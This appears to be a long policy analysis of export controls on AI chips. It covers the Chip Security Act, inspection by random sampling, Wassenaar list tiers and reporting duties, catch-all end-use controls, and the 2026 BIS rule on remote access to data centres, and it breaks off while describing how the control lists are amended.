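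The Chip Security Act's slow timeline is a weakness. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger who says she has no legal training, quotes the committee's text, which gives the Commerce Department a year to require the first mechanisms, up from 180 days in the original version. The department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and could take another two to require them, so if the bill became law in December 2026, they might not be required until December 2030. Rehman also objects that the text mentions only "periodic" audits, which give a smuggler time to bring borrowed chips back. The wording would let the department order surprise visits but does not require them.

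The bill's best chance of passing is to be added to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding it and two others, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal says he was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Negotiators have softened the MATCH Act's servicing rules, so companies such as ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines in China but would not face a complete ban. By contrast, when NSG members approve the sale of a dual-use machine, the approval also covers the minimum technology needed to repair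 it.

A fourth bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, passed the Senate in May and would set up a whistleblower programme at BIS that pays informants, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Warner's office.

### Who would inspect

So far most of the checking has fallen to the seller. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, but that Nvidia had never knowingly diverted any. He said Nvidia had tried to check shipments to Megaspeed, a company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of its chips. The chips often sat in boxes for weeks or months before being set up, and Megaspeed blocked some inspections. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports his testimony that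 Nvidia came to suspect Megaspeed of keeping some boxes from its inspectors. Nvidia then stopped selling to the company. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is still investigating.

A location signal would not have helped with chips in boxes, since they were not switched on, but an inspector with the right to open any box would have needed little time. Suppose a company declares 10,000 H100s and has secretly passed on 760, about enough to reach the 12 million TPP in BIS's November rule. An inspector who picks 38 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing, because 0.924³⁸ is about 0.05. If only 100 were gone, the inspector would need to check about 300 for the same chance. IAEA inspectors also use random samples to verify stores of nuclear material.

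Nvidia had no right of access, and its only sanction was to give up a customer. When a government obstructs the IAEA, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, and NSG members should consult one another and consider suspending sales. Nvidia also has a conflict of interest because it has to investigate its own customers, while the IAEA earns nothing from selling reactors. BIS officials would be free of that conflict, but they can enter a foreign data centre only if the host government allows it, and some governments will not want the United States to know what is inside.

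Inspectors can confirm that every chip is in place without learning what the chips have computed. Nuclear inspectors have an easier job here because enrichment changes the uranium and leaves traces they can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth. A chip looks the same after training a forbidden model, so inspectors would need reliable hardware logs or access to the operator's records. Companies would resist both to protect their trade secrets.

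Nuclear inspections began under bilateral agreements in the 1950s, when the United States sold reactors and kept the right for its own officials to inspect them. During the 1960s it handed much of that work to the IAEA. Chip inspections could develop the same way, with BIS officials visiting the largest foreign data centres first and a joint body taking over later. Rehman suggests that an official register of every exported chip's location and user, which the Chip Security Act would allow but not require, could one day help verify a treaty. But the IAEA already existed when the United States began handing over its inspections, and the Soviet Union was a member. No such body exists for data centres, and China, which makes its own AI chips, would have to help create one.

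## Wassenaar's basic, sensitive and very sensitive lists

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement rely mainly on telling one another what they have sold and refused to sell, and do not inspect their customers. Every item on the Dual-Use List needs an export licence, and an item's tier mainly determines how much a government must report about it and how soon. Sharing this information suits the aim of preventing "destabilising accumulations", because a country can build up a dangerous stock through purchases that each look harmless to the supplier.

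The tiers are nested. The Dual-Use List, which officials also call the Basic List, covers all controlled dual-use items. The Sensitive List repeats some of the Basic List's entries, often with narrower specifications, and the Very Sensitive List repeats some of the Sensitive List's. A chemical, by contrast, is on only one of the CWC's schedules. Until 2003 Wassenaar members called their lists Tier 1, Tier 2 and the "sub-set of tier 2".

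For example, the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) puts sonar that locates objects by transmitting sound below 5 kHz on the Sensitive List. The same equipment is also on the Very Sensitive List if it works between 30 Hz and 2 kHz and is louder than 210 decibels. Low-frequency sound travels far under water, so navies can use these systems to find distant submarines.

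### How members choose items for each list

Negotiators agreed the criteria for the Dual-Use List in 1994, two years before the Wassenaar Arrangement began work. The arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018) reprints them with the later criteria for the list's two annexes, the Sensitive List and the Very Sensitive List. An item qualifies for the Dual-Use List if it is one of the "major or key elements" in a country's own development, production, use or enhancement of military capabilities. An item qualifies for the Sensitive List if it is a key element "directly related" to advanced conventional capabilities and its spread would significantly undermine the arrangement's objectives. The Very Sensitive List includes only the sensitive items that are "essential" to the most advanced capabilities.

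None of these phrases contains a number, and members set the thresholds item by item. Two engineers could easily disagree about whether a sensor is "directly related" to an advanced capability, but not about whether a missile can carry 500 kg for 300 km. An advantage of the vague wording is that it stays current even when the thresholds go out of date, because what counts as "the most advanced" changes as technology improves. A criterion such as "essential to the most capable AI models" would also stay current, but officials would still need a number to apply it.

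Members also weigh four practical questions:

- Can buyers get the item from countries outside the group?
- Can governments control its export effectively?
- Can they specify it clearly and objectively?
- Does another regime already control it?

AI chips do reasonably well on these tests. TPP gives a clear specification, no other regime covers them, and customs officers can at least look for them, although smugglers have got some into China. They do worst on foreign availability, because China makes AI chips and is not a Wassenaar member. As China's chips improve, the case for listing American chips of the same speed weakens.

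Model weights are harder to control with lists like these, because they are easy to copy and hard to specify by capability. General notes at the front of the Dual-Use List also exempt software and technology "in the public domain", so a developer that published its weights for anyone to download would probably need no licence, however capable the model.

Evans (2009), in *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, identifies three assumptions behind international co-operation on technology controls. Governments assume they can define the items, control their transfer and know whom to direct the controls against. The four tests cover the first two. Wassenaar's members never settled the third, since the arrangement officially targets no state. Its members include Russia and Ukraine, which went to war with each other in 2022.

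A note to the Sensitive List criteria would probably keep most AI chips off the Sensitive and Very Sensitive lists. Under the note, members should not include materials or components in general commercial use, and data-centre chips are the standard product of a large industry. The Dual-Use List has no such note, but members don't have to report sales of items that are only on that list. However, a footnote lets members decide "in special circumstances" that a controlled item warrants transparency. A Wassenaar register of chip sales would have to use this footnote unless members changed the criteria.

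### What each list obliges members to report

The table lists the duties in the Wassenaar Arrangement's founding text. They apply to sales to non-members, so they do not cover a sale from Germany to India, which is a member.

| | Dual-Use List | Sensitive List | Very Sensitive List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | Required | Required | Required |
| Refusals | Totals, twice a year | Each refusal, preferably within 30 days and at most 60 | As for the Sensitive List |
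| Licences issued or goods transferred | No report | Totals, twice a year | As for the Sensitive List |
| Undercutting another member's refusal | No notice | Notice to all members, preferably within 30 days and at most 60 | As for the Sensitive List |
| Care in licensing | National discretion | National discretion | "Extreme vigilance", under national conditions and criteria |

Reports of refusals also contain more detail for the upper lists. For the Dual-Use List, a government gives the destination country, the item, the number of licences and units refused, and the reason. For the upper lists, it adds the names and addresses of the intended buyer and any agents, and the buyer's stated use for the goods. Reports of sales give only the item, the number of units and the country, so members learn the names of buyers that another member refused but not of those it supplied. This makes sense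 for the arrangement's purposes, because officials need a name to recognise a refused buyer who tries another country, while they can see a national build-up in the totals.

The undercutting rule applies when a member approves a sale essentially identical to one that another member has refused in the past three years. Suppose a government refuses to sell a towed sonar array to a foreign navy on 1 March. It has until 30 April to tell the other members. The same week, the navy applies to a second government, which approves the sale on 10 April without having heard of the refusal. Once the second government learns of the refusal, it must tell the other members about its approval by 9 June. Neither government has broken a rule, but the navy may already be using the array by then.

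A government that knows of the refusal may still approve the sale, since a refusal places no obligation on other members. NSG members, by contrast, should consult the government that refused before they approve a dual-use sale.

The founding text did not define "extreme vigilance", but said that members would compare their practices later. In 2000 they produced a list of good practices for the top tier. It recommends that governments license each export individually, consult across their own agencies, and consider whether the quantity and technical level of the goods suit the stated use. Governments may visit the buyer before deciding, if the buyer's country consents, and may later check that the goods arrived. The list is non-binding, and members noted that not all of them followed every practice.

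A 2006 document allows much looser treatment for the two lower tiers. A government may give a named exporter a global licence to send unlimited quantities of specified goods to an approved group of countries, provided the exporter keeps records. Members can therefore approve exports of Sensitive List items in bulk, as long as they still report the totals.

### The tiers in national law

The United States added its own licensing restrictions to the very sensitive list. American exporters can ship some controlled goods without applying for a licence, for example under exceptions for low-value shipments or civilian customers. An archived US government guide for exporters, *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*, explains that the government removed very sensitive items from five of these exceptions, apart from certain exports to the European Union, Japan and Canada.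 Exporters therefore had to apply for a licence to ship these items to most destinations.

Sensitive items stayed eligible for some licence exceptions, but BIS's *Part 743* requires exporters to report what they ship under them twice a year, stating the item, the number of units and the destination country. These shipments involve no licence application, so BIS needs the reports to count the goods. Exporters do not have to report sales to other Wassenaar members. That group still included Russia in the March 2026 text, although separate American sanctions block nearly all sales to Russia.

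The UK Government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) marks the tier in the margin, with W for the Wassenaar Dual-Use List, WS for sensitive and WVS for very sensitive. Other letters identify items from the missile, nuclear and chemical lists, so an exporter can see which regime a control comes from. The Australian Government's *Defence and Strategic Goods List 2021* (2021) prints the sensitive and very sensitive lists as separate sections at the end.

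Computers and chips rank low in this scheme. In the December 2022 edition of the Wassenaar Arrangement's lists, the Very Sensitive List has no items in the electronics or computers categories. The Sensitive List includes computers hardened against radiation. One of the qualifying thresholds is a dose of 5,000 gray, roughly a thousand times a lethal dose for a person. The list also covers powerful microwave chips and transistors of the kind used in radar, and atomic clocks for spacecraft, but not the processors that train and run AI models. Fast general-purpose computers were once on the Sensitive List, but members removed them in 2001 and 2002. The British list of December 2025 marks those above a performance threshold as W only.

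Members kept the software and know-how for making fast computers on the Sensitive List until 2022, two decades after they removed the computers. Similarly, they removed machine tools in 2002, but the list still covers software and technology for developing the most precise ones. The missile regime bans the export of factories for similar reasons, and a Wassenaar-style list for AI would likewise put the technology for making advanced chips in a higher tier than the chips.

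National lists sometimes lag behind Wassenaar's. The British list still marks some computer software and technology as sensitive, apparently under pre-2022 rules. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page, which carries the version members agreed in December 2025, warns that changes may take effect at different times in different countries.

Some newer British entries have no regime mark. They include quantum computers, computers that contain certain listed chips, and the technology for making chips with gate-all-around transistors, a recent design in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side. The European Union numbers such entries in a "500" series, which Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* describes as emerging technologies that the regimes had not agreed to control. Governments can still license these exports but have no Wassenaar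 duty to report them, so the exchange of information misses some of the technology that matters most for AI chips.

### A register of AI chip sales

The United States has collected such figures before. While fast computers were still on the Sensitive List, exporters who shipped them under one licence exception had to report the number of units, the destination and the performance of each computer, according to an old US guide, *Non-Graphic Version Type of Reporting Required Chart*. Countries that supply AI chips could revive the practice and share the results. They could, for example, report every refusal and every sale above 12 million TPP, the figure in BIS's November 2026 rule on overseas data centres.

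Such a register would show how much computing power each country was importing. Suppose the half-yearly totals showed that several suppliers had together sent one country the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. The other governments could compare the total with the country's electricity supply. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone would need up to 70 megawatts. If the country's data centres could power only half of them, the rest would probably be in storage or in another country. Wassenaar guidance on arms purchases already has officials ask whether a state is buying more than it is likely to need, which may be a sign of diversion.

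The refusals would help in a different way, because if Washington refused an export to a company in Malaysia, other suppliers would have the company's name and address within two months. Members can also exchange intelligence about "projects of concern", including who is involved, how advanced the work is and what technology is missing. For a planned AI cluster, they might report that the developer still lacked high-bandwidth memory.

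The existing form for approved sales would be a serious weakness, however, because it leaves out the buyer. If one company bought 500 H100s from each of five supplier countries, each order would come to about 7.9 million TPP, below the reporting threshold, but together they would reach 39.6 million. Even if suppliers reported every order, the register would show only that 2,500 chips had gone to the buyer's country, and it would look the same if five universities had bought them. A register meant to find large clusters needs the buyer's name and the site, and a threshold that counts a buyer's orders together.

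American rules already offer better models, as the table shows. Since 2025, chip factories have also had to report to BIS on advanced AI chips they make for certain designers.

| | Names the buyer | What it counts | When it is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar report on sensitive sales | No, only the country | Units | Twice a year |
| US report on high-performance computers | Yes, with address | Units, with model, serial number and performance | By the end of the following month |
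| US chip factory report | Only the chip's designer | Units, with product names | Within 30 days of each quarter's end |

The computer report comes closest to what a chip register needs, because it links each machine to a user. But it covers only certain destinations and goes only to BIS. The factory report shows how many chips a designer has received but not where the designer sells them. Factories may also leave out sales to designers that BIS has separately approved, so these reports cover only part of the market.

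Timing would be another problem. If an American exporter ships a sensitive item under a licence exception on 2 January, its report is not due until 1 August, and BIS then has to pass on the totals. A buyer who took two months to install 32,500 H100s could finish a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP by early June. The report would come too late to stop the run, though it would still have some value because the chips would keep working for years. Monthly reports would help, and companies that track their own deliveries could probably produce them.

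Members treat everything they exchange as privileged diplomatic communication. Without that promise, few governments would share details of their companies' customers. But confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking whether the system works. The Wassenaar Arrangement's statement on its work in 2025 says that members "continued to exchange information on transfers" but gives no figures in that passage. The public learned how many AI chips BIS had approved for China only because the chairman of a congressional committee released the records. A confidential register would have given those figures only to diplomats.

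Confidentiality may not reassure the suppliers either. Under the present rules, an American notice naming a refused Chinese buyer and the reason for the refusal would also go to Russia. Governments share anything beyond the agreed notifications voluntarily, so a cautious government could include little detail in its notices. Another member could ask through diplomatic channels who had bought a large shipment, but the text does not oblige the supplier to answer.

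Governments also have a lot of discretion over what they report. They need to report refusals and sensitive sales only when these are "relevant to the purposes of the Arrangement", which include not impeding genuine civil trade. A supplier might argue that a cloud company's order for chips is ordinary business. The phrase "essentially identical transaction" is also open to interpretation. If one government refused a company 10,000 H200s and another then approved 7,600 MI325Xs, the company would get the same total TPP from a different product. A chip register would need to define an identical transaction by buyer and total computing power.

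Participation is the bigger obstacle. Wassenaar's members include neither China nor Taiwan, where TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced chips. American rules cover many chips made in Taiwan, so BIS would supply most of the entries and learn little from the rest. The register would become much more informative if China reported its exports of Huawei chips. China might accept a duty to report more easily than the other regimes' rules, because China would not have to refuse sales or admit inspectors, and it would see the American figures in return. Russia joined Wassenaar on roughly those terms in 1996, although members have been slower to trust one another with details than to agree on the forms.

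## Controls on end use and end user for items no list names

The NSG's dual-use list covers frequency changers that reach 600 hertz, and several manufacturers of industrial motor drives sell standard models that stop just short of that. Danfoss, a Danish company, limits its drives to 590 hertz and cites export control as the reason. The difference matters little for either textile mills or uranium enrichment. A centrifuge rotor driven at 590 hertz instead of 600 would spin 1.7 per cent more slowly and lose only about 3 per cent of its separating power.

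These companies have a legitimate reason for the limit, since they want to sell to mills without applying for a licence each time. Any control parameter creates the same incentive, and Nvidia's H20 is the best-known AI chip designed to stay below one. Lowering the threshold to 500 hertz would bring more mills under licensing and encourage companies to build 490-hertz drives. Governments therefore supplement their lists with catch-all controls, which require a licence for an unlisted item because of its intended use or user. Under these controls, the seller of a 590-hertz drive needs no licence to supply a mill but does need one to supply a secret centrifuge plant.

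### The regimes' three clauses

The missile regime's clause, in the MTCR Guidelines, obliges a government to require a licence for an unlisted item once it has informed the exporter that the item may be intended for a missile or drone that delivers weapons of mass destruction. An exporter that is aware of such a purpose must notify the authorities, who decide whether the export needs a licence. Officials can therefore act on a possibility, but the exporter must notify them only if it is aware that the items "are intended" for that use. Manned aircraft are exempt here too, so the clause does not cover unlisted parts for a bomber.

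The NSG adopted its clause in 2004. Members should require a licence for unlisted items that are or may be intended for a "nuclear explosive activity", which covers work on a nuclear explosive device or its components, from research to maintenance. Each member decides who must know about the intended use, and what they must know, for the requirement to apply. The clause is narrower than the test for listed goods, which also covers nuclear plants outside IAEA inspection. If a country claims that its uninspected centrifuges will only make reactor fuel, officials can use the clause to stop a shipment of 590-hertz drives only if they conclude that the plant may serve a bomb programme.

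Wassenaar's members agreed a statement on unlisted dual-use items in December 2003. It applies the missile regime's two triggers to military end use, but only for exports to countries under a UN arms embargo or a regional one that the exporting state observes. Each state writes its own definition of "military end-use", though the statement suggests use in conjunction with an item on the state's military list.

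| | MTCR | NSG | Wassenaar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use that triggers the control | Missiles and drones for weapons of mass destruction | Nuclear explosive activity | Military end use |
| Destinations | Any | Any | Countries under certain arms embargoes |
| If officials inform the exporter | Licence required | Left to national law | Licence required |
| If the exporter is aware | Must notify; officials decide | Left to national law | Must notify; officials decide |

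None of the clauses covers AI development as such. A Chinese company that trains a frontier model to sell subscriptions is not building a missile or a bomb, and the UN has no arms embargo on China. A catch-all for AI therefore needs to define its own prohibited use.

### Knowledge and names in European and American law

Article 4 of the European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation combines the three clauses. It requires a licence for any unlisted item once officials have informed the exporter that the item may be intended for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their missiles, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. The same rule covers parts for military goods that left the EU without a licence. An exporter that knows of such a purpose must notify its national authority and wait for a decision. Member states may also require a licence when the exporter only has grounds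 to suspect one of these purposes.

It is doubtful whether the EU's military clause reaches Chinese buyers. The regulation counts embargoes that the EU's Council, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe or the UN Security Council has formally adopted, but European leaders announced their 1989 embargo on China in a summit declaration. The United Kingdom, which observes the same embargo, removed the doubt for its exporters in 2022 by adding China to the destinations its military clause covers.

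American law omits the notification step, so an exporter that knows its product will go into a nuclear weapons programme needs a licence straight away. The nuclear clause is also wider than the NSG's, since it covers uninspected nuclear activities and some parts of the fuel cycle. "Knowledge" in the American rules includes awareness of a high probability, and officials may infer it if a company ignores facts it knows or deliberately avoids learning them.

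BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a company by letter, without changing any list. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send its H20 chip to China because the chips might end up in a supercomputer there, according to Nvidia's disclosure to investors. The H20's TPP was well under the limit in the main chip entry. Such a letter takes effect at once but binds only its recipient, so officials have to write to each competitor with a similar chip.

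BIS has also tried advance notice, a step between a full control and a letter. Its October 2023 rules required exporters to notify it before shipping a few high-end gaming chips to embargoed countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. BIS then had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence.

A second American control does not require the exporter to judge how an item will be used. Since 1997 BIS has published an Entity List of companies, institutes and people that it considers a risk. Exporters need a licence to send most of them anything that American export rules cover, even ordinary goods such as desk lamps. BIS added Huawei in May 2019. The EU has no general list of this kind, though its sanctions on Russia name companies that face stricter treatment.

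Exporters can quickly check a buyer's name, but the buyer can evade that check by registering a new company. The chip rules therefore also cover ownership, and since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever that company operates. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains that BIS repeated this requirement in guidance of May 2026.

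### An order for 400 drives

Suppose a manufacturer in the EU receives an order for 400 of its 590-hertz drives from a trading company in a country that belongs to none of the regimes. The buyer says the drives will run water pumps. The manufacturer checks and finds that the drives fall below the control list's threshold and that neither the buyer nor its shipping agent is on the sanctions lists.

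Next the manufacturer asks who will use the drives and where, and requests a signed statement. The buyer names a water company but will not give the site. It declines installation and training, yet wants a guarantee that the frequency will hold steady to 0.1 per cent, which no pump needs. The manufacturer now suspects a nuclear use but doesn't know of one. It could probably ship the drives lawfully if its member state has kept to the regulation's basic wording, but it needs a licence if the state has added "grounds for suspecting".

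A careful company would write to its licensing authority in either case. Suppose officials there have intelligence that the same shipping agent once handled goods for a centrifuge programme. They inform the manufacturer, which then may not ship without a licence. It can apply for one, but officials will probably refuse. They also alert customs and the other member states, in case the buyer tries a manufacturer elsewhere.

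An American manufacturer would face the question of knowledge sooner. BIS publishes a list of "red flags", such as a customer who turns down routine installation, and tells exporters to resolve them before going ahead. If the company can't, it should drop the sale or apply for a licence, and the agencies may take up to 90 days to decide on the application. If it ships anyway and the drives later turn up in a centrifuge plant, prosecutors can argue that it deliberately avoided the truth.

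Neither manufacturer had to find out what the drives were actually for, and only the officials had any chance of knowing. The system works best when companies report odd orders that look harmless on paper and officials can compare them with intelligence. It works badly if companies never ask questions, or if officials take so long to answer that companies stop reporting.

### Malaysia's permit rule for AI chips

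On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry announced that, with immediate effect, anyone exporting high-performance AI chips of American origin, or moving them through the country, needed a permit. Malaysia's list of strategic items did not include these chips, so the ministry applied the catch-all section of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which covers unlisted goods, to the whole class. A company that knows or reasonably suspects that an unlisted item will be misused must notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping it.

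The ministry described the step as closing a gap while it considered adding the chips to the list. A catch-all suits this purpose because a government can apply it at once, without a regime's consent. But the permit covered only chips leaving or passing through Malaysia, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in a Malaysian data centre without anything crossing the border.

### The American rule on remote access

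American law allowed this kind of rental for years. BIS advised in 2009 that supplying computing capacity over the internet was not subject to its export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needed a licence to receive advanced chips but could rent the same chips from another company there. US officials suspect Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the smuggling investigation, of selling such access to Chinese companies, according to McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026).

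The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule of 19 November 2026 narrows the gap with an end-use control. The chips it covers are already on the American list, but shipments to many countries would otherwise need no licence. An exporter now needs one if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides a "significant" volume of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. American rules call the countries under arms embargo group D:5. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists 22 members of the group as of January 2025, including China, Russia, Iran and Venezuela. BIS reviews applications case by case.

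The regulation defines "significant" as more than 12 million TPP, or at least 759 H100s. The Biden administration's abandoned diffusion rule of January 2025 would have given most countries a quota of 790 million TPP each, about 66 times that threshold.

The control also applies after delivery. Suppose a Norwegian cloud company buys 2,000 H100s and rents 500 of them to the Irish subsidiary of a Shanghai company. Those 500 total 7.9 million TPP, so the rental needs no licence. Six months later the customer wants another 300, which the Norwegian company supplies from a second site in Finland. If the two sites share work over a network, they count as "linked" and the total is 12.7 million. The cloud company then needs a licence, even if it never dealt with the original American exporter.

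Morrison Foerster lists further details:

- The control covers AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory shipped separately.
- American rules usually disregard a small share of American parts in a foreign-made product. This control does not, so a foreign-built server with covered American chips inside it still counts.
- Data centres that already supplied such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
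- A separate grace period of 30 days covers certain shipments that were already on their way.

The exemption for recommender systems covers chips only while they do that work. A Chinese online retailer could rent 5,000 H100s to choose which products its customers see, but if it switched the chips to training a large language model, the data centre would need a licence.

BIS had already imposed due-diligence duties similar to the rule's on sales to China. Under the January 2026 policy, an exporter of H200s must describe how the buyer will screen its own customers and list intended remote users in certain countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The November rule extends this kind of checking to data centres that may never have dealt with BIS.

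The rule's second part, on destinations, restores earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries, including one that the United States watches because of missile technology. It also adds five countries where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore. The Secretary of Commerce may add more after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Exports to companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter reports them monthly (Stan, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026). An American cloud company in Johor can therefore receive chips without the licence that a Malaysian company there would need.

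Malaysia is on the list despite having its own permit rule. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for choosing the five. BIS could reply that publishing such evidence might expose its sources, but without it the five governments cannot tell what they must do to get off the list. They do know that the Commerce Department is considering import restrictions and further export controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

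The administration also made the rule in an unusual way. BIS announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it. According to Johnson, BIS invoked the 2018 export control statute to skip the usual advance notice and comment. The rule is already in force, and the public has until 19 January 2027 to comment. A consensus-based regime would have needed much longer, but its members would have agreed to enforce the result.

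The 12 million figure is also a threshold, so customers have an incentive to stay just below it. A Chinese company could rent 758 H100s indefinitely, because TPP measures speed, not how long the chips run. At 40 per cent of peak speed, those chips would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, just under the European AI Act's 10²⁵ threshold. The company could also rent 758 from each of four unconnected providers. It could not easily combine them to train a single model, but it could run four separate experiments or answer customers' queries.

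### Models, algorithms and training data

Software is harder to control than remote access to a chip, which at least involves a machine at a known address. In a 2026 analysis for SIPRI, Kolja Brockmann finds that the rules for applying export controls to AI algorithms, training data and finished models are open to interpretation, and that many states are unsure how to apply them.

Control lists cover software "specially designed or modified" for a listed item, and technology "required" for that item to reach its controlled performance. Brockmann applies these two tests to the stages of building a model. A basic machine-learning algorithm would usually fail the "required" test, even if the finished model passes, because engineers use the same algorithm for many other purposes. The intended use is hardly easier to tell from raw data, but it becomes clear once a developer selects and labels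 the data for a particular job.

Annotators might mark roads, fields and rivers in one set of aerial photographs for a mapping company, and tank models and radar vehicles by angle of view in another. A licensing officer could reasonably conclude that the second set is required for a targeting system. Brockmann notes that many arms manufacturers collect and label their own data or commission a proprietary set, which makes such cases easier to decide.

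General-purpose models are much harder to classify. A company that sells a language model to millions of customers has not specially designed it for any weapon, even if an army uses it to plan strikes. Brockmann accepts that governments cannot control every widely useful model without seriously disrupting trade and AI development. The remaining option is catch-all controls, which can cover an unlisted model if the buyer wants it for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military use in some embargoed countries.

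Even catch-all controls do little to restrict many models. They probably do not cover published weights, because of the public-domain exemption, and they also leave a gap for models used over the internet. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that BIS has not traditionally treated foreigners' use of software on an American server as an export, provided they cannot download the software and receive no controlled technology. On that reading, a weapons engineer abroad could question an American chatbot without any export taking place, unless the answers contained controlled technology.

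Brockmann's proposals mostly concern clarity. He wants states to announce which uses of AI should trigger controls, possibly with the strictest treatment for fully autonomous weapons, and to explain how they interpret "required" and "specially designed". Wassenaar or the EU could also list specific sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition. He suggests extending military end-use controls to some high-risk users and countries, which would loosen the link to arms embargoes. The proposals suit specialised military and surveillance models better than general-purpose ones, because an exporter couldn't tell from a government announcement what an ordinary-looking customer plans to do.

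### Doubtful knowledge, compliance costs and uneven use

Companies complain that a knowledge test doesn't tell them when they have asked enough, and a hypothetical example shows why this is a real difficulty. Suppose one order in a thousand for frequency changers comes from a secret weapons programme. Warning signs appear in 90 per cent of those orders, but also in 5 per cent of honest ones, because honest customers can be secretive or disorganised. Among 100,000 orders, 90 weapons programme orders and 4,995 honest ones would show warning signs. Fewer than two in a hundred of these suspicious orders would come from the weapons programme, far below the "high probability" in the American definition of knowledge.

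Warning signs alone therefore seldom give a company knowledge, but they do help it identify which orders to report. The reply to the complaint is that companies have to resolve their doubts or report them, which is easier than correctly judging a stranger's intentions. Under the informed trigger, a company that has received a letter then knows whether it needs a licence. This reply is weaker for a data centre, because a customer may change what it runs on the chips from one day to the next.

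A rule can also impose costs beyond the transactions it covers. Nvidia told its partners to halt AI server shipments to four South-East Asian countries after the November rule, and cloud business worth $12.58 billion was delayed or cancelled, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Banks put related loans on hold. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) describes suppliers and investors pulling back from anything related to China. Much of that business might have qualified for a licence, since BIS promised case-by-case review. Some of it may return once companies know how BIS decides, and the threshold and the recommender exemption spare many ordinary customers. But lenders dislike waiting for a government to decide whether their borrower may operate, and a vague rule can deter more trade than regulators intended.

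Morrison Foerster calls several of BIS's statements in the rule about the legal status of earlier remote-access arrangements "contestable". Companies that relied on the 2009 opinion have a fair grievance if BIS now suggests that they were breaking the law. Officials can answer that the opinion covered renting out computing power, not buying chips on behalf of a forbidden buyer. The two may be hard to tell apart if a data centre has only one customer.

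These controls are hard to enforce because officials have to prove what an exporter knew. The informed trigger avoids this problem, since officials need only show that the company received the letter and shipped anyway. Officials may not notice a software transfer at all. Brockmann says that authorities have to rely on special procedures such as audits with digital forensics, and that some researchers and companies do not realise they are exporters. SemiAnalysis says restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total reached China, even though the chips were on a control list and officials could have inspected shipments for them.

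States also apply catch-alls unevenly. Each government decides what counts as military use and how much suspicion is enough to require a licence, so the same 400 drives might need a licence in one country but not in another. Sharing information about refusals helps a little. The NSG encourages members to tell one another about catch-all refusals, and Wassenaar members agreed to exchange information on theirs. But members might not treat another member's suspicion as enough reason to refuse an order, particularly if that member cannot share the intelligence behind it.

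The United States deals with this by applying its own rules abroad, as the November rule does with a Norwegian data centre. That makes the control more uniform than any regime's clause, at least for American chips. It does not cover Huawei's chips, and other governments can adopt the same method. China's 2020 export control law has its own catch-all and allows Beijing to restrict sales to named foreign buyers, a power it used against American defence companies in 2025.

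## How the lists are amended and what happens when a member blocks

Catch-all controls let a government restrict an unlisted product immediately, but companies can plan much more easily for a published list entry than for a letter from an official. Governments therefore usually try to get a worrying product onto a list, which in the supplier regimes requires every member's agreement.

### From a proposal to national law

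A Wassenaar amendment starts when one member government drafts new wording for a list entry and sends it to the others. Technical specialists then discuss it in the Experts Group, which usually meets several times a year in Vienna. They ask, for example, whether a threshold would catch ordinary commercial goods and whether non-members already make the item. If nobody objects, the text goes to the plenary meeting in December. A single objection at either stage stops it. In the NSG and the MTCR, technical experts also review proposals first.

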